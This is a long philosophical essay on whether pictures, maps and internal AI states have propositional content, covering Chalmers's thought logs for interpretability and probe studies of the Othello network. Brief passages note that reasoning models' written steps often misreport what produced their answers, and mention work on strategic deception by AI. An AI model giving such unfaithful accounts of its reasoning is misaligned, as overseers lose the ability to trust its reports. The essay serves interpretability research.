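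Gregory develops a view of this kind using William H. Rau's 1890s photograph of a railway line at Duncannon, Pennsylvania. A lawyer could produce it in court to show that a train was on the track near Duncannon at a certain time. Someone else could dishonestly present it as showing what things looked like near Macclesfield in England. A person who knows nothing about where the photograph comes from can still see how it shows things as looking "from somewhere".

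Gregory compares this person to someone who joins a conversation late and hears "He is a boy". The newcomer doesn't know who "he" is, but understands what the speaker has said about him. The newcomer has grasped the predicate "_ is a boy", which has a gap where a name would go. On Gregory's account, the basic content of a photograph is also a predicate, but it applies to viewpoints. A viewpoint is a place and a direction. The photograph is accurate relative to a viewpoint if the surroundings are laid out from there as the photograph shows them.

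A predicate isn't true or false by itself. "_ is red" is accurate of the cup and inaccurate of the plate, and becomes part of something true only when a name fills the gap. Gregory therefore agrees with Crane that an accurate picture is not automatically true. But once someone fills the gap, the result is an ordinary proposition, which people can believe, deny or negate. The lawyer can fill it in two ways, by pointing to a particular viewpoint or by claiming only that some viewpoint near Duncannon, within a day of the time in question, was like this.

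The account also explains what was right in Crane's remarks about assertion. A person who silently holds up a photograph with no context has asserted nothing, but neither has a person who writes "_ is a boy" on a card. Gregory thinks that holding up the photograph may be enough to assert something if everyone already knows which viewpoint is at issue. William Mitchell's *How to Do Things with Pictures* credits philosophers such as John Bennett with the related point that a picture and its label together can work like a declarative sentence. Gombrich's woodcut, for example, is the predicate, and the caption "Damascus" or "Mantua" fills the gap.

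Gregory's view covers only pictures that show how things look, so it excludes Picasso's *Ma Jolie*, which depicts a woman and a guitar more like an abstract diagram. For photographs and realistic drawings, it seems better than Grzankowski's view because it explains why we can fully understand a picture before anyone knows what would make it true. But the two views are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Grzankowski favours treating a picture's content as a set of possible worlds, and he needs only to add a viewpoint to each world to get something very close to Gregory's predicate.

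### Content and target

Greenberg's theory adds two distinctions to the viewpoint, one between content and target and one between singular and attributive content. For example, a French print from the early 1800s shows the Great Sphinx at Giza without a nose. Its singular content is the particular things it depicts, such as the Sphinx and the pyramid behind it. Its attributive content is the properties it gives them, such as the missing nose. Its target is a scene, a possible situation seen from a particular viewpoint at a particular time. The picture is accurate if and only if those particular things have those properties in the target scene.

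The artist's purposes usually determine a picture's target, and for an ordinary photograph the target is whatever was in front of the lens. The target can be something the artist has never seen, such as the Sphinx from the air, or as it will look in a hundred years. Some pictures have no target, including doodles and the diagrams that come with flat-pack furniture. Those diagrams give instructions and don't aim to be accurate.

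Greenberg uses two imaginary cases to show that these elements are independent. In the first, an artist sits at an empty desk to draw it, but hallucinates Cubey, a particular cube that was in the garden the day before, and draws it on the desk. The drawing is a picture of Cubey even though Cubey isn't there, so what a picture is of doesn't depend on what its target contains. In the second, the artist saw Cubey on the desk yesterday and sits down in a forest today to draw the trees, but hallucinates yesterday's scene in place of the forest and draws that. The drawing matches the desk in every respect but is still inaccurate, because its target is the forest.

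The artist of the second drawing set out to draw what was in the forest and failed. A highly skilled artist with a bad memory fails in the same way, by drawing exactly what she meant to draw but getting the place wrong. The second drawing could still be accurate of some other scene, as Greenberg allows for any picture.

Greenberg and Gregory differ mainly over singular content. Suppose a photograph shows a red cup on a table, and the owner then replaces the cup with an identical one. If someone uses the photograph to show what is on the table now, it is accurate on Gregory's account, because everything looks right from that viewpoint. On Greenberg's account it is inaccurate, because it is a picture of the first cup. This difference might matter to a detective, though not to most people looking for a cup. Resemblance can't settle which cup the photograph depicts, since it resembles both equally.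 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the simple theory that a picture depicts whatever it noticeably resembles.

Greenberg compares the fit between a picture's content and its target to a proposition's being true at a possible world. The comparison is close, but a picture needs a viewpoint as well as a world. A plain sentence is normally about the actual world, whereas nothing about the world makes one viewpoint the right one for a picture. This difference is a good reason to treat pictures and sentences separately in a theory of meaning, but not to deny that pictures can be true.

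### False claims with accurate photographs

On 9 August 1997, the front page of the British newspaper *The Mirror* showed a photograph of Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed facing each other, apparently about to kiss. In the original photograph, Fayed was facing another way. *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019) argues that the newspaper lied to its readers, although many definitions of lying require the liar to say something and would count this only as misleading them. Someone who is asked about a party and wants to hide that he is going may answer "I have to work late", and can later insist that he never said he wasn't going. The newspaper couldn't make a similar denial, because by printing the picture it committed itself to the claim that the two were facing each other.

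The same essay points out that people can mislead with unedited photographs. A genuine picture of two people facing each other may suggest that they were talking when they weren't. The person showing it can still deny claiming that they talked, so the case is more like the remark about working late.

Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023), in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*, explain how someone can make a false assertion with an accurate, unedited photograph. They distinguish two ways in which the assertion can be indirect. The first is in its target. Suppose a traveller asks a hotel what its beach looks like now, and the hotel sends a photograph from ten years ago. The photograph accurately shows the beach as it was then, but the hotel's assertion is about the beach today, and it is false if the sea has since washed the sand away. The second is in its content. Suppose someone asks whether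 a holiday was any good and gets a photograph of heavy rain in reply. The answer is presumably no, which is false if the sender enjoyed the rain, even though the photograph may be accurate.

If the beach has stayed the same, the hotel's assertion is true, but sending the old photograph still seems wrong. Lewerentz and Viebahn call such assertions fishy, and explain this by the indirectness of the target. Their account also makes sense of Gombrich's example of wartime propaganda, in which one side put false labels on real photographs. The photographs accurately showed the scenes in front of the camera, but the propagandists used them to make false assertions about other scenes. Gombrich was right that the falsehood came from the use of the picture, but the picture was also part of how the propagandists made the assertion. A label such as "enemy atrocity" would have told readers very little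 without it.

### An invented face and a long nose

A portrait of an invented person has no singular content, because the painter had nobody in mind. On Gregory's view, it expresses a predicate that isn't applied to anyone, so it is neither true nor false. Counting it as true if someone, somewhere, looks like that would make it true by accident, and Gregory denies that people understand paintings in galleries as making any such claim. They just appreciate how the painting shows things as looking. Grzankowski can treat the portrait like a sentence in a novel, which expresses a proposition that the novelist doesn't assert. On both views, the painter has made no mistake.

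But a picture of nobody in particular can be inaccurate if it has an informative purpose. An encyclopedia's drawing of an eagle depicts no individual bird, and perhaps no eagle has ever stood in exactly that position, but the drawing would still be wrong if it showed the eagle with four legs. Greenberg proposes that the target of such a picture is a set of possible scenes in which an eagle looks as eagles normally do, and that the picture is accurate if it fits at least one of them. It doesn't have to fit them all, because it shows the light coming from one side and the wings in one position, and isn't meant to show that eagles always look like that. The same account would cover a drawing of a typical patient in a medical textbook. Letitia Meynell, criticising Laura Perini's work on scientific images, thinks we can analyse them without focusing on truth. For the eagle, at least, it makes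 little difference whether we call the four-legged drawing false or inaccurate.

If a cartoonist draws a caricature of a politician with a nose twice its real length, the drawing is inaccurate on a literal reading and may fit some long-nosed stranger better than the politician, but it is still a picture of the politician. This supports Greenberg's view that what a picture is of doesn't depend on whom it fits best.

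Yet readers don't complain that the cartoonist got the nose wrong. One explanation is that caricature has its own rules of interpretation, under which a very long drawn nose stands for a fairly long real one, just as a black-and-white drawing doesn't represent its subject as grey. Another is that the assertion is indirect in its content, in Lewerentz and Viebahn's sense. The drawing shows an absurdly long nose, and the cartoonist uses it to assert that the politician has a big one, as someone might say "His nose is a mile long". The second explanation is simpler, because it doesn't require special rules for converting the length of a drawn nose into that of a real one. Either way, a picture that misrepresents the shape of a face can be used to assert something true about it. If the police put the same drawing on a wanted poster, the length of the nose would be an error.

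### Iconic format and perception

Crane and Sainsbury were interested in pictures because they thought perception is like picturing. Tyler Burge and Ned Block have developed a related view, on which perception has an iconic format and is not propositional.

In an iconic format, each part of the representation represents part of the scene, which Jerry Fodor called the picture principle. If you cut a photograph of a table in half, each half is a photograph of part of the table. In a sentence, only some parts are meaningful, and the grammar determines which. "That cup is red" contains the string "cup is", which doesn't represent any part of the cup or its colour. An icon also tends to represent several properties together. A writer can mention a cup without giving its colour or position, but a painter has to give it a position.

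For Burge, the content of a perceptual state is more like the phrase "that red cup" than the sentence "That cup is red". The state picks out a particular thing and characterises it as red and as a cup, but it doesn't apply a predicate to it as a sentence does. It is accurate if the thing the perceiver is seeing is a red cup. Burge holds that without predication there is no proposition, so the state is accurate without being true. Block also stresses that perception lacks logical structure, with nothing that corresponds to "not", "or" or "if". A person who looks at a table and notices that there is no spoon has made a judgement based on what she sees, and on Block's view the "no" belongs to that judgement.

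The picture principle alone can't establish that perception is not propositional. A list of sentences giving the colour of each pixel in a photograph also has parts that represent parts of the scene, and each of those parts is a sentence. Grzankowski argues more generally that perception could differ from belief in its vehicles and still have the same kind of content. Fred Dretske, for example, held that pictures and sentences carry the same kind of information in different ways. The view that experience has propositional content is widespread, and according to Grzankowski, Block's own work from 1996 held it or came very close to it.

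Kalpokas (2020), in *Perception as a propositional attitude*, says that the notion of propositional content depends crucially on what one takes propositions to be, and this applies to Burge and Block as well as to Crane. If a proposition is just a way of dividing up the possibilities, then any perceptual state that can be accurate has propositional content, whatever its format. Burge requires propositional content to have predicates and logical structure, and in that sense seeing a cup plausibly involves no proposition.

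One difficulty for Burge's view is explaining how seeing gives people reasons for their beliefs. Grzankowski thinks the explanation is simpler if seeing and believing both have propositional content. But the difference between them may be small, since someone who sees that red cup and comes to believe that it is red has added a predicate but no new information about the cup.

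## Chalmers's generalised propositional attitudes

If a map on paper can be true or false, then perhaps a state inside an animal or a machine can be too, if it works enough like a map. Chalmers's proposal depends on this. He wants to explain AI systems the way people explain one another, by what they take to be true and what they are trying to bring about. The explanation shouldn't fail just because a system stores its information in a form other than sentences.

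Chalmers concedes that a description of a chess program's algorithm often predicts its next move better than a description of its goals. But the algorithmic description is hard for people to follow and doesn't explain why the program made the move. It can also miss what two programs have in common if they work differently inside but both give up a rook to win. Chalmers therefore argues for "propositional interpretability", which means explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour through its attitudes to propositions. Much of the research he discusses finds only concepts. A pattern of activity that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge is like a single word, and finding it doesn't show whether the model takes the bridge to be open or closed.

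### A log of thoughts

Chalmers sets the challenge of building a system that keeps a running record of another system's propositional attitudes. His toy example of this "thought log" covers one chess move. It records, in order, the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of moving the queen there, and the move itself. The format resembles one that David Lewis proposed in 1974 for interpreting an imaginary man called Karl. Each of Lewis's entries gives a belief or desire, its degree and time, and a sentence that expresses its content.

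A complete log may be impossible because the number of attitudes may be infinite. Someone who believes that the cup is red arguably also believes, dispositionally, that the cup is red or the moon is made of cheese, and the same goes for endless other added clauses. Chalmers suggests recording only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or letting the user search for attitudes of a certain kind. He would also like the log to give the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

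In January 2025, Chalmers found no broad and reliable way to do any of this. One method he examined comes from Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled its internal activity for the tower's name, so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activity one part at a time to see which part brought the answer back. Editing the model at that point made it answer "Rome" and advise people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which would be odd if the edit had changed a belief. Researchers also have to choose the fact in advance, as they do with probes, so the method can't reveal an attitude they didn't think to look for.

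Sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a model's activity using a few features from a very large set, are more open-ended. One that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. But the method is better at finding concepts than at showing how they combine. Feng and colleagues came closer to a log in 2024. They used probes to identify names and countries and another probe to determine which belonged together, so the output was a whole proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps in sentences, which look like a ready-made log but are often an inaccurate account of what led to the answer.

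### Thermostats, mice and bees

Many philosophers doubt that AI systems have beliefs or desires, because they think these require, for example, consciousness or understanding. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining a broader notion, the generalised propositional attitude. In some sense a thermostat clearly has a goal and represents the temperature, even if it doesn't want or believe anything, and a generalised propositional attitude requires no more than this. He also leaves open which kinds of attitude a system can have, whereas Lewis's format includes only belief and desire. An AI system's attitudes might follow quite different psychological principles from a person's, but Chalmers expects one principle to hold for both, that a system with a goal will tend to do what it represents as a way of reaching that goal.

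Chalmers's later paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes language models as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He defines quasi-belief using interpretivism, the view that someone's beliefs are those attributed to them by the best interpretation of their behaviour. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers uses interpretivism only to stipulate what "quasi-belief" means, not as a theory of belief.

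Other philosophers have begun to use the earlier term. The programme for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's 2026 annual conference lists a talk by Tom-Felix Berger that defines strategic deception by AI in terms of generalised propositional attitudes. Chalmers's paper is still only a draft. He put it online in January 2025 with notes to himself about passages he meant to add, and the publication list in his *Curriculum Vitae* showed no later version in July 2026.

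His other generalisation is about the contents of attitudes. Chalmers's examples are simple systems, including a mouse, a bee and the thermostat. Suppose a mouse's brain contains something like a map of a field, with acorns marked under the oak. Chalmers argues that this state represents the world as being a certain way, which it may or may not be. If a squirrel has taken the acorns, the map is wrong. So the state has a content that can be true or false, and we can specify that content without a sentence, either as a set of possible worlds or as a spatial structure (an arrangement of things in space). An attitude to such a content seems close enough to a belief to belong in the same category.

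Crane and Burge would object to the word "true" here. But Chalmers can replace it with "perfectly accurate" without loss, because he only needs a standard that each possible world either meets or doesn't.

The two ways of giving the content are nearly equivalent in a simple case. If the field is divided into nine cells, like the valley map, there are 512 possible arrangements of acorns. If the absence rule holds for the mouse's map, the map's content is the set of worlds with one particular arrangement, and that arrangement is also the spatial structure. A bee that has found clover in one cell might represent only the direction and distance from the hive to the clover. Its state would then be true of 2⁸ = 256 arrangements of clover, because it would represent nothing about the other eight cells.

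Neither content includes where the animal is, and a hungry mouse needs to know that. If the mouse could be in any of the nine cells, there are 512 × 9 = 4,608 combinations of arrangement and position, and a perfect map still leaves nine of them possible. Rolls explains in *Hippocampal Revolutions* that place cells in rodents represent where the animal is, whereas many neurons in the same system in primates respond to the place the animal is looking at. To include the animal's position, Chalmers's sets of worlds need a small repair, which is to mark a position and a time in each world, just as a photograph needs a viewpoint on Gregory's account.

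It is harder to determine which field the map is about. If someone carries the sleeping mouse to a second field with the same layout, nothing in its brain changes, but the map may now be about the second field. On the most popular theories, the content of a mental state depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so a log of internal states alone couldn't identify the field. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the environment or restricting the log to "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker. For the mouse, a narrow entry might be "acorns under the tree north of here".

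Chalmers admits that the term is stretched when the object of an attitude isn't a proposition. If a mouse fears a particular owl, the object of its fear is the owl, which can't be true or false. One could say the mouse really fears that the owl will eat it, but it isn't obvious that all fear, or all love, works like that.

### The same entry for a map and a list

Suppose a computer stores the mouse's field as nine sentences, one for each cell. The list and the map are true of the same arrangement, so on the possible-worlds account they have the same content, and a thought log would have the same entry for both. Camp therefore warns that the account risks making the question about maps trivial. She adds that the differences in format remain. Anyone who adopts the account has to explain them by the different forms in which a system can hold the same information, and the old debate about maps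 becomes a debate about those forms.

The differences can matter to someone who wants to predict behaviour, as Chalmers does, because the computer and the mouse can make different errors even though their log entries were identical. If the computer's storage degrades, it might lose any one of the nine sentences, whereas a degraded map might blur, so that the mouse digs one cell away from the acorns.

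A stricter definition of a proposition may not avoid the problem. Camp discusses John Anderson's 1978 proposal, which requires propositions to have truth-values, to stay the same across some range of paraphrases, and to follow explicit rules of formation. This probably excludes pictures, since nobody has found rules that distinguish a well-formed picture from an ill-formed one. But maps and graphs meet all three requirements, so Anderson's proposal also makes maps propositional by stipulation.

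The triviality objection isn't a serious problem for Chalmers, because he wants a broad category. As Camp notes, the possible-worlds notion isn't completely trivial, since it excludes attitudes to objects, like the mouse's fear of the owl. But the objection limits what his argument can show. To call the mouse's map a generalised propositional attitude is to say that it has content and plays some role like that of a belief or a goal. This is compatible with Camp's view that maps lack propositional structure, and with Mácha's that they aren't "propositions proper". If a log is also going to record format, the natural place is in Chalmers's optional entries about mechanisms.

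### Belief, goal or supposition

Suppose a thermostat's dial is set to 20 degrees and its sensor also reads 20. Both states have the same content, that the room is at 20 degrees. The sensor's state is like a belief, because it is wrong if the room is colder. The dial's state is like a goal, because the heating comes on if the room is colder. A more complex thermostat might also calculate how long the boiler would take to warm the room if the room were at 12 degrees. It would then represent the room as being at 12 only as a supposition, so it wouldn't be mistaken if the room were warmer.

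So neither the content alone nor a correlation with the facts settles which attitude a system has. When a thermostat works well, its reading and its setting are nearly always the same, so a probe trained to detect that the room is at 20 degrees could be responding to either. To tell them apart, we have to intervene, such as by warming the sensor or turning the dial, and see what else changes. Chalmers recognises a version of this difficulty. Probes suit belief-like states, but he sees no obvious way to extend them to goals without independent information about the system's goals.

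The same holds for maps. The drugstore chain's floor plan was an order to the staff and a description for the customers, and nobody could tell from the plan itself which use was intended. The two uses may also be hard to separate inside an animal. Grid cells are neurons in rodents that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced locations, and researchers long thought they measured space. Charlotte Boccara of the University of Oslo, interviewed in Nautilus' *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain's Map of the World*, thinks they also carry information about goals. If so, a log entry like "food under the oak" might describe a state that both records where the food is and directs the mouse there.

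This is more a gap in the available methods than an objection to Chalmers's framework, since every entry in his log includes a label for the attitude. But it means that researchers who find a map inside a system must still identify the system's attitude to it. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* makes the same point about rats, whose maps explain little until researchers have linked them to action and to the brain's reward systems.

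### What sentences leave out

Lewis's log, like Chalmers's toy example, uses sentences. If the mouse's map puts the acorns 11.3 metres from its burrow, slightly east of north, the entry "There are acorns north of the burrow" omits the distance and the exact direction. A longer entry can include them. As with the photograph written out pixel by pixel, how much the log leaves out depends only on how many sentences we are willing to write, though nobody could read a million entries for each glance.

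Perception may be harder to log. Chalmers says that seeing that something is red and spherical is arguably a propositional attitude, but its content may be too rich for words. He suggests either using a special tool that conveys the content directly, for example by giving the interpreter an experience of red, or settling for a less rich description, such as a mathematical specification of the colour. He also allows for propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, and thinks a log might need new notation for them.

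Some of the notation for spatial content already exists. A log could contain a map, labelled to show whether the system believes it or aims at it. The reader could then see that the acorns are on the way to the stream, which is hard to see from a table of coordinates. A colour specification would let an engineer work out which objects the system will confuse, which is what the log is for in most cases. But it is less satisfactory than a map because it doesn't convey what it is like for the system to see red, if it is like anything.

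Sentences can also attribute too much to the mouse. "There are acorns under the oak" uses the concept of an oak, which the mouse may lack. Perhaps it just has a mark for food at a certain spot. A reader who takes the sentence at face value may expect the mouse to recognise other oaks, or to know that acorns grow on them. This raises the question of whether animals' maps involve concepts at all.

### Cognitive maps and concepts

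The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" for what rats learn about a maze, but did not define it. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* distinguishes several later uses. In a trivial one, a cognitive map is any mechanism that helps an animal find its way, so even a habit of turning left would count. More demanding uses require a representation that models the layout of the animal's surroundings. Many neuroscientists locate such maps in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, but researchers still dispute whether rats rely on them to navigate.

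Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, argue that cognitive maps in mammals are probably non-conceptual, and so unlike beliefs and desires. Both of their arguments draw on empirical work and rest on a structural difference between these maps and conceptual states.

The Generality Constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in 1982, illustrates the kind of difference that could matter. By this principle, anyone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. Evans held that all real thought works this way, but perception doesn't. The brain uses the speed of sound and the distance between the ears to work out where a sound is coming from, but that doesn't mean it can represent the speed of light or the distance between any other two things. Similarly, a creature might be able to detect hawks diving on beetles but not beetles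 diving on hawks.

A cognitive map partly passes this test. If the mouse can represent acorns under the oak and an owl by the stream, it can presumably represent acorns by the stream and an owl under the oak. But if the map works as Camp thinks paper maps do, every combination represents something as being at some location, so the mouse couldn't use it to represent that the owl is older than the oak.

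Whether this bears on Chalmers depends on whether "non-conceptual" describes a state's content or the state itself. Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, distinguishes two views. Evans thought that thoughts and perceptions have different kinds of content. Others think the content can be the same but the states differ, for instance because thinking uses sentences in the head and seeing doesn't. Chalmers can accept the second view without changing his account, since he meant his generalised attitudes to cover states with unfamiliar formats.

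Evans's view would be more awkward, because a log that gave "acorns under the oak" as the content of both a mouse's map and a person's belief would treat two kinds of content as one. Grzankowski gives a good reason to resist this view. Content is supposed to be what different representations have in common, as when someone believes just what she sees, and having two kinds of content makes that harder to explain. The Generality Constraint doesn't require two kinds either, because we can explain it by a thinker's abilities, such as the ability to think about Sally and to combine that with any property the thinker can think about.

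The drawbacks of Evans's view may be smaller than Grzankowski suggests. Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, accepts non-conceptual content but holds that it can stand in rational relations to beliefs. Seeing a yellow cup doesn't just cause me to believe that it is yellow but gives me a reason to believe it, even if the seeing involves no concepts. If that is right, a log could record a map as the system's reason for a belief whichever view of content is correct. Schwartz and Fresco's conclusion is therefore compatible with Chalmers's proposal, though it gives a good reason not to assume that the system has the concepts used in a log entry.

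*Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* warns that comparing mental formats to public ones, such as maps and pictures, can often mislead. A paper map has a reader who can look at any part of it in any order, and there may be nothing similar in a mouse's hippocampus. This doesn't undermine Chalmers's argument, which needs only a state that represents how things are arranged. But it is a reason not to assume that everything philosophers have established about paper maps, including the absence rule, also applies to mental maps.

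### More than one interpretation

Marcus Ashby's *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises an older problem for thought logs. W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson argued that several incompatible interpretations can equally fit everything an agent says and does. If they are right, a system may have no unique set of beliefs and goals, and hence no unique log. The log's contents would depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

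Different combinations of beliefs and desires can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a mouse can look for acorns under the oak or berries under the hedge, and it goes to the oak. Perhaps it gives each place a 0.5 chance of having food and values acorns at 6 and berries at 4. The oak then scores 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the hedge 0.5 × 4 = 2. Or perhaps it values both foods at 5 and gives the oak a 0.6 chance and the hedge 0.4. The scores are again 3 and 2, so the mouse would still choose the oak.

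More evidence would help in this case. If the mouse always takes the acorns when offered both acorns and berries, the first interpretation looks better. But Ashby, following Quine and Davidson, claims that rival interpretations can remain even after we have applied every constraint, including the assumption that the agent is ideally rational. (Interpretivists usually also assume charity, meaning that the agent is mostly right about the world, and Mácha objects to that separately.) Ashby concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to leave a single interpretation.

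In the 2025 draft, Chalmers already wants to work from a system's computational states as well as its behaviour. He describes two kinds of evidence about what a state represents: information, which is what the state correlates with, and use, which is what the state leads the system to do. He thinks use alone often leaves the content indeterminate. Information might settle the mouse's case, if researchers found one quantity in its brain that tracked how often each place had food and another that tracked how much it liked the food. Internal evidence isn't enough by itself either, and Friedman and Duede (2026) insist in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that behaviour is needed too. Combining all the evidence may still leave several interpretations, but there should be fewer of them.

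Ashby's objection therefore seems stronger against Chalmers's later notion of quasi-belief, which uses interpretivism's definition, than against the thought log. How much it matters in practice depends on where the remaining interpretations differ. Some differences would be as harmless as that between Celsius and Fahrenheit on a thermostat. But the difference matters if one log lists a dangerous outcome as the system's goal and an equally good log lists it only as something the system expects.

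## Map-like and picture-like states inside multimodal models

We stipulated that the mouse had a map in its head. In a real network, many things vary with the layout of a room without being a map of it. For instance, a model may take longer to answer when a photograph shows more objects, but the delay doesn't depict them. Before asking whether an internal state is a map or picture that could be wrong, we need to know what makes it a representation at all.

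### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property of its inputs. Harding divides the network at some layer. The layers up to that point turn an input into a vector of activations, and the remaining layers turn the vector into an output. The vectors represent a property if they carry information about it, the remaining layers use that information to do the network's task, and a vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. These conditions aren't meant as a strict definition, because theories of representation spell out the details differently, but philosophers of cognitive science widely accept some version of all three.

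A state can be false only if the information condition is fairly weak. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. A state that carries the information that there is a spoon, in this sense, can't occur without a spoon. A probe that detects spoons with 95 per cent accuracy shows only a correlation, which leaves room for error.

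The use condition calls for interventions as well as probes, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also stresses.

Misrepresentation would occur if light on a knife handle produced the vector that normally goes with a spoon, and the later layers then output "spoon". For Harding, the vector is incorrect because it makes the rest of the network process the photograph as though it had a property it lacks. Harding requires that a representation can be wrong because this helps to explain failures. If a language model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps it classified "waltzes" as a verb, but this explanation makes sense only if the model can get parts of speech wrong.

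Not everyone thinks the misrepresentation condition is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success at a task, so misrepresentation doesn't explain failure by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the condition redundant for belief, since any representation of truth could assign a claim the wrong truth-value. These are reasons not to list the condition separately, but they don't show that a representation could be unable to misrepresent. If a network uses a state as a sign of spoons, and the state can occur without a spoon, the state can misrepresent, though it is often harder to say exactly what it would be wrong about.

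### The Othello network

The best-studied example involves no images. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to continue lists of moves such as "F4". The training data never mentioned a board, rules or colours. After training on 20 million random games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy, because a version trained without games opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games, had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

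Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the state of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes, like the spoon probe described earlier, were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. Probes with an extra layer were wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the model's best layer, compared with about 25 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This result met the information condition.

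To test whether the model uses this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of one disc changed, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The model wrongly included or left out an average of 2.68 moves without the intervention and 0.12 with it. When they repeated the test with boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is stronger evidence that the activations represent the board itself, and not just the moves that led to it, because no sequence of legal moves leads to an impossible board.

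The state also behaves more like a belief than a supposition. In one case, Li and colleagues flipped a disc in the fifth layer, and the next layer flipped it back. The model stopped undoing the change only after they repeated the edit in later layers. So a process in the network keeps the state consistent with the moves, much as a belief is supposed to match the world.

### What later work found

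A probe with an extra layer is itself a small network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the worry that the probe, not the model, computed the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues addressed this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the model encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were over 99 per cent accurate from the middle layers on. The earlier linear probes had failed because the same disc switches between "mine" and "yours" on every turn. As with the photograph's viewpoint and the mouse's position, what the state represents about the board depends on whose turn it is.

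*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines how much of this accuracy a probe could get just from who played where, without working out which discs changed colour. This baseline gives much of the board, but the linear probe still recovered 92 per cent of what remained above it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

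The same recheck suggests how the state could be false without any tampering. A player with no legal move has to pass, and the list of moves doesn't mark passes. The model predicted a legal move in 99.94 per cent of positions overall but only 98.67 per cent of those after a pass. If the model misses a pass, it should mistake all of one player's discs for the other's. The figures don't show that this causes its mistakes, but a probe could be used to check.

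According to Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, the model first updates the state of the board and then works out legal moves from it. They looked for neurons that respond when a particular line of discs makes a move legal, and switched them off. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.76 per cent of positions where a different line did. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the model uses these neurons to find moves that the line makes legal, but the low figure of 7.7 per cent means that it usually has other ways of finding them.

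Vafa, Chang and colleagues are more sceptical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. The output boards often contained errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. In another test, the networks learned arbitrary new labels for a few boards and then had to label others. They tended to label different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover just "enough of" the board to calculate the next move.

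This makes it less clear what the state represents. Suppose a corner disc is white, the probe classifies it as black, and the difference doesn't affect which moves are legal. If the state represents the full board, it is false. If it represents only that the board allows certain moves, it is true whether the disc is white or black, much as the valley map without the absence rule was true of 64 arrangements. The interventions can't settle which it represents, because their success is measured only by changes in the predicted moves.

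Vafa and colleagues' test measures how a network learns new tasks, which may differ from what its activations contain during a game. The linear probes are accurate about nearly all squares. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers an explanation of why a network would track squares that don't matter yet. The network may compute now what later predictions will need, or it may use the same machinery for squares that matter and squares that don't. I would therefore call the state false when it is wrong about a square that affects the next move, and leave open whether errors about other squares make it false.

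### A board or a list of squares

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the Othello result with the example of someone who discovers a grid made of two kinds of seeds, which shows the exact state of a game in progress. The grid is clearly a map, but the network has only a vector of 512 numbers at each step. Even if that vector represents the board, it may not have a map-like format.

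*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. Ordinary linear probes treat the board as 64 × 3 = 192 unrelated directions, one for each square in each state. Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe with a vector *r* for each square, a vector *f* for each of the three states, and a matrix *B* that it computes from the model's activations. The probe scores each possible state of a square as *r*ᵀ*Bf* and picks the state with the highest score. In theory, *B* is a sum of 64 products, each binding one square to its state.

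This probe also reached 99 per cent accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. When Lee and colleagues plotted the vectors for the squares, the rows and columns of the board were visible. Replacing one product in *B*, or several at once, changed the model's predicted moves as it should, with almost no errors.

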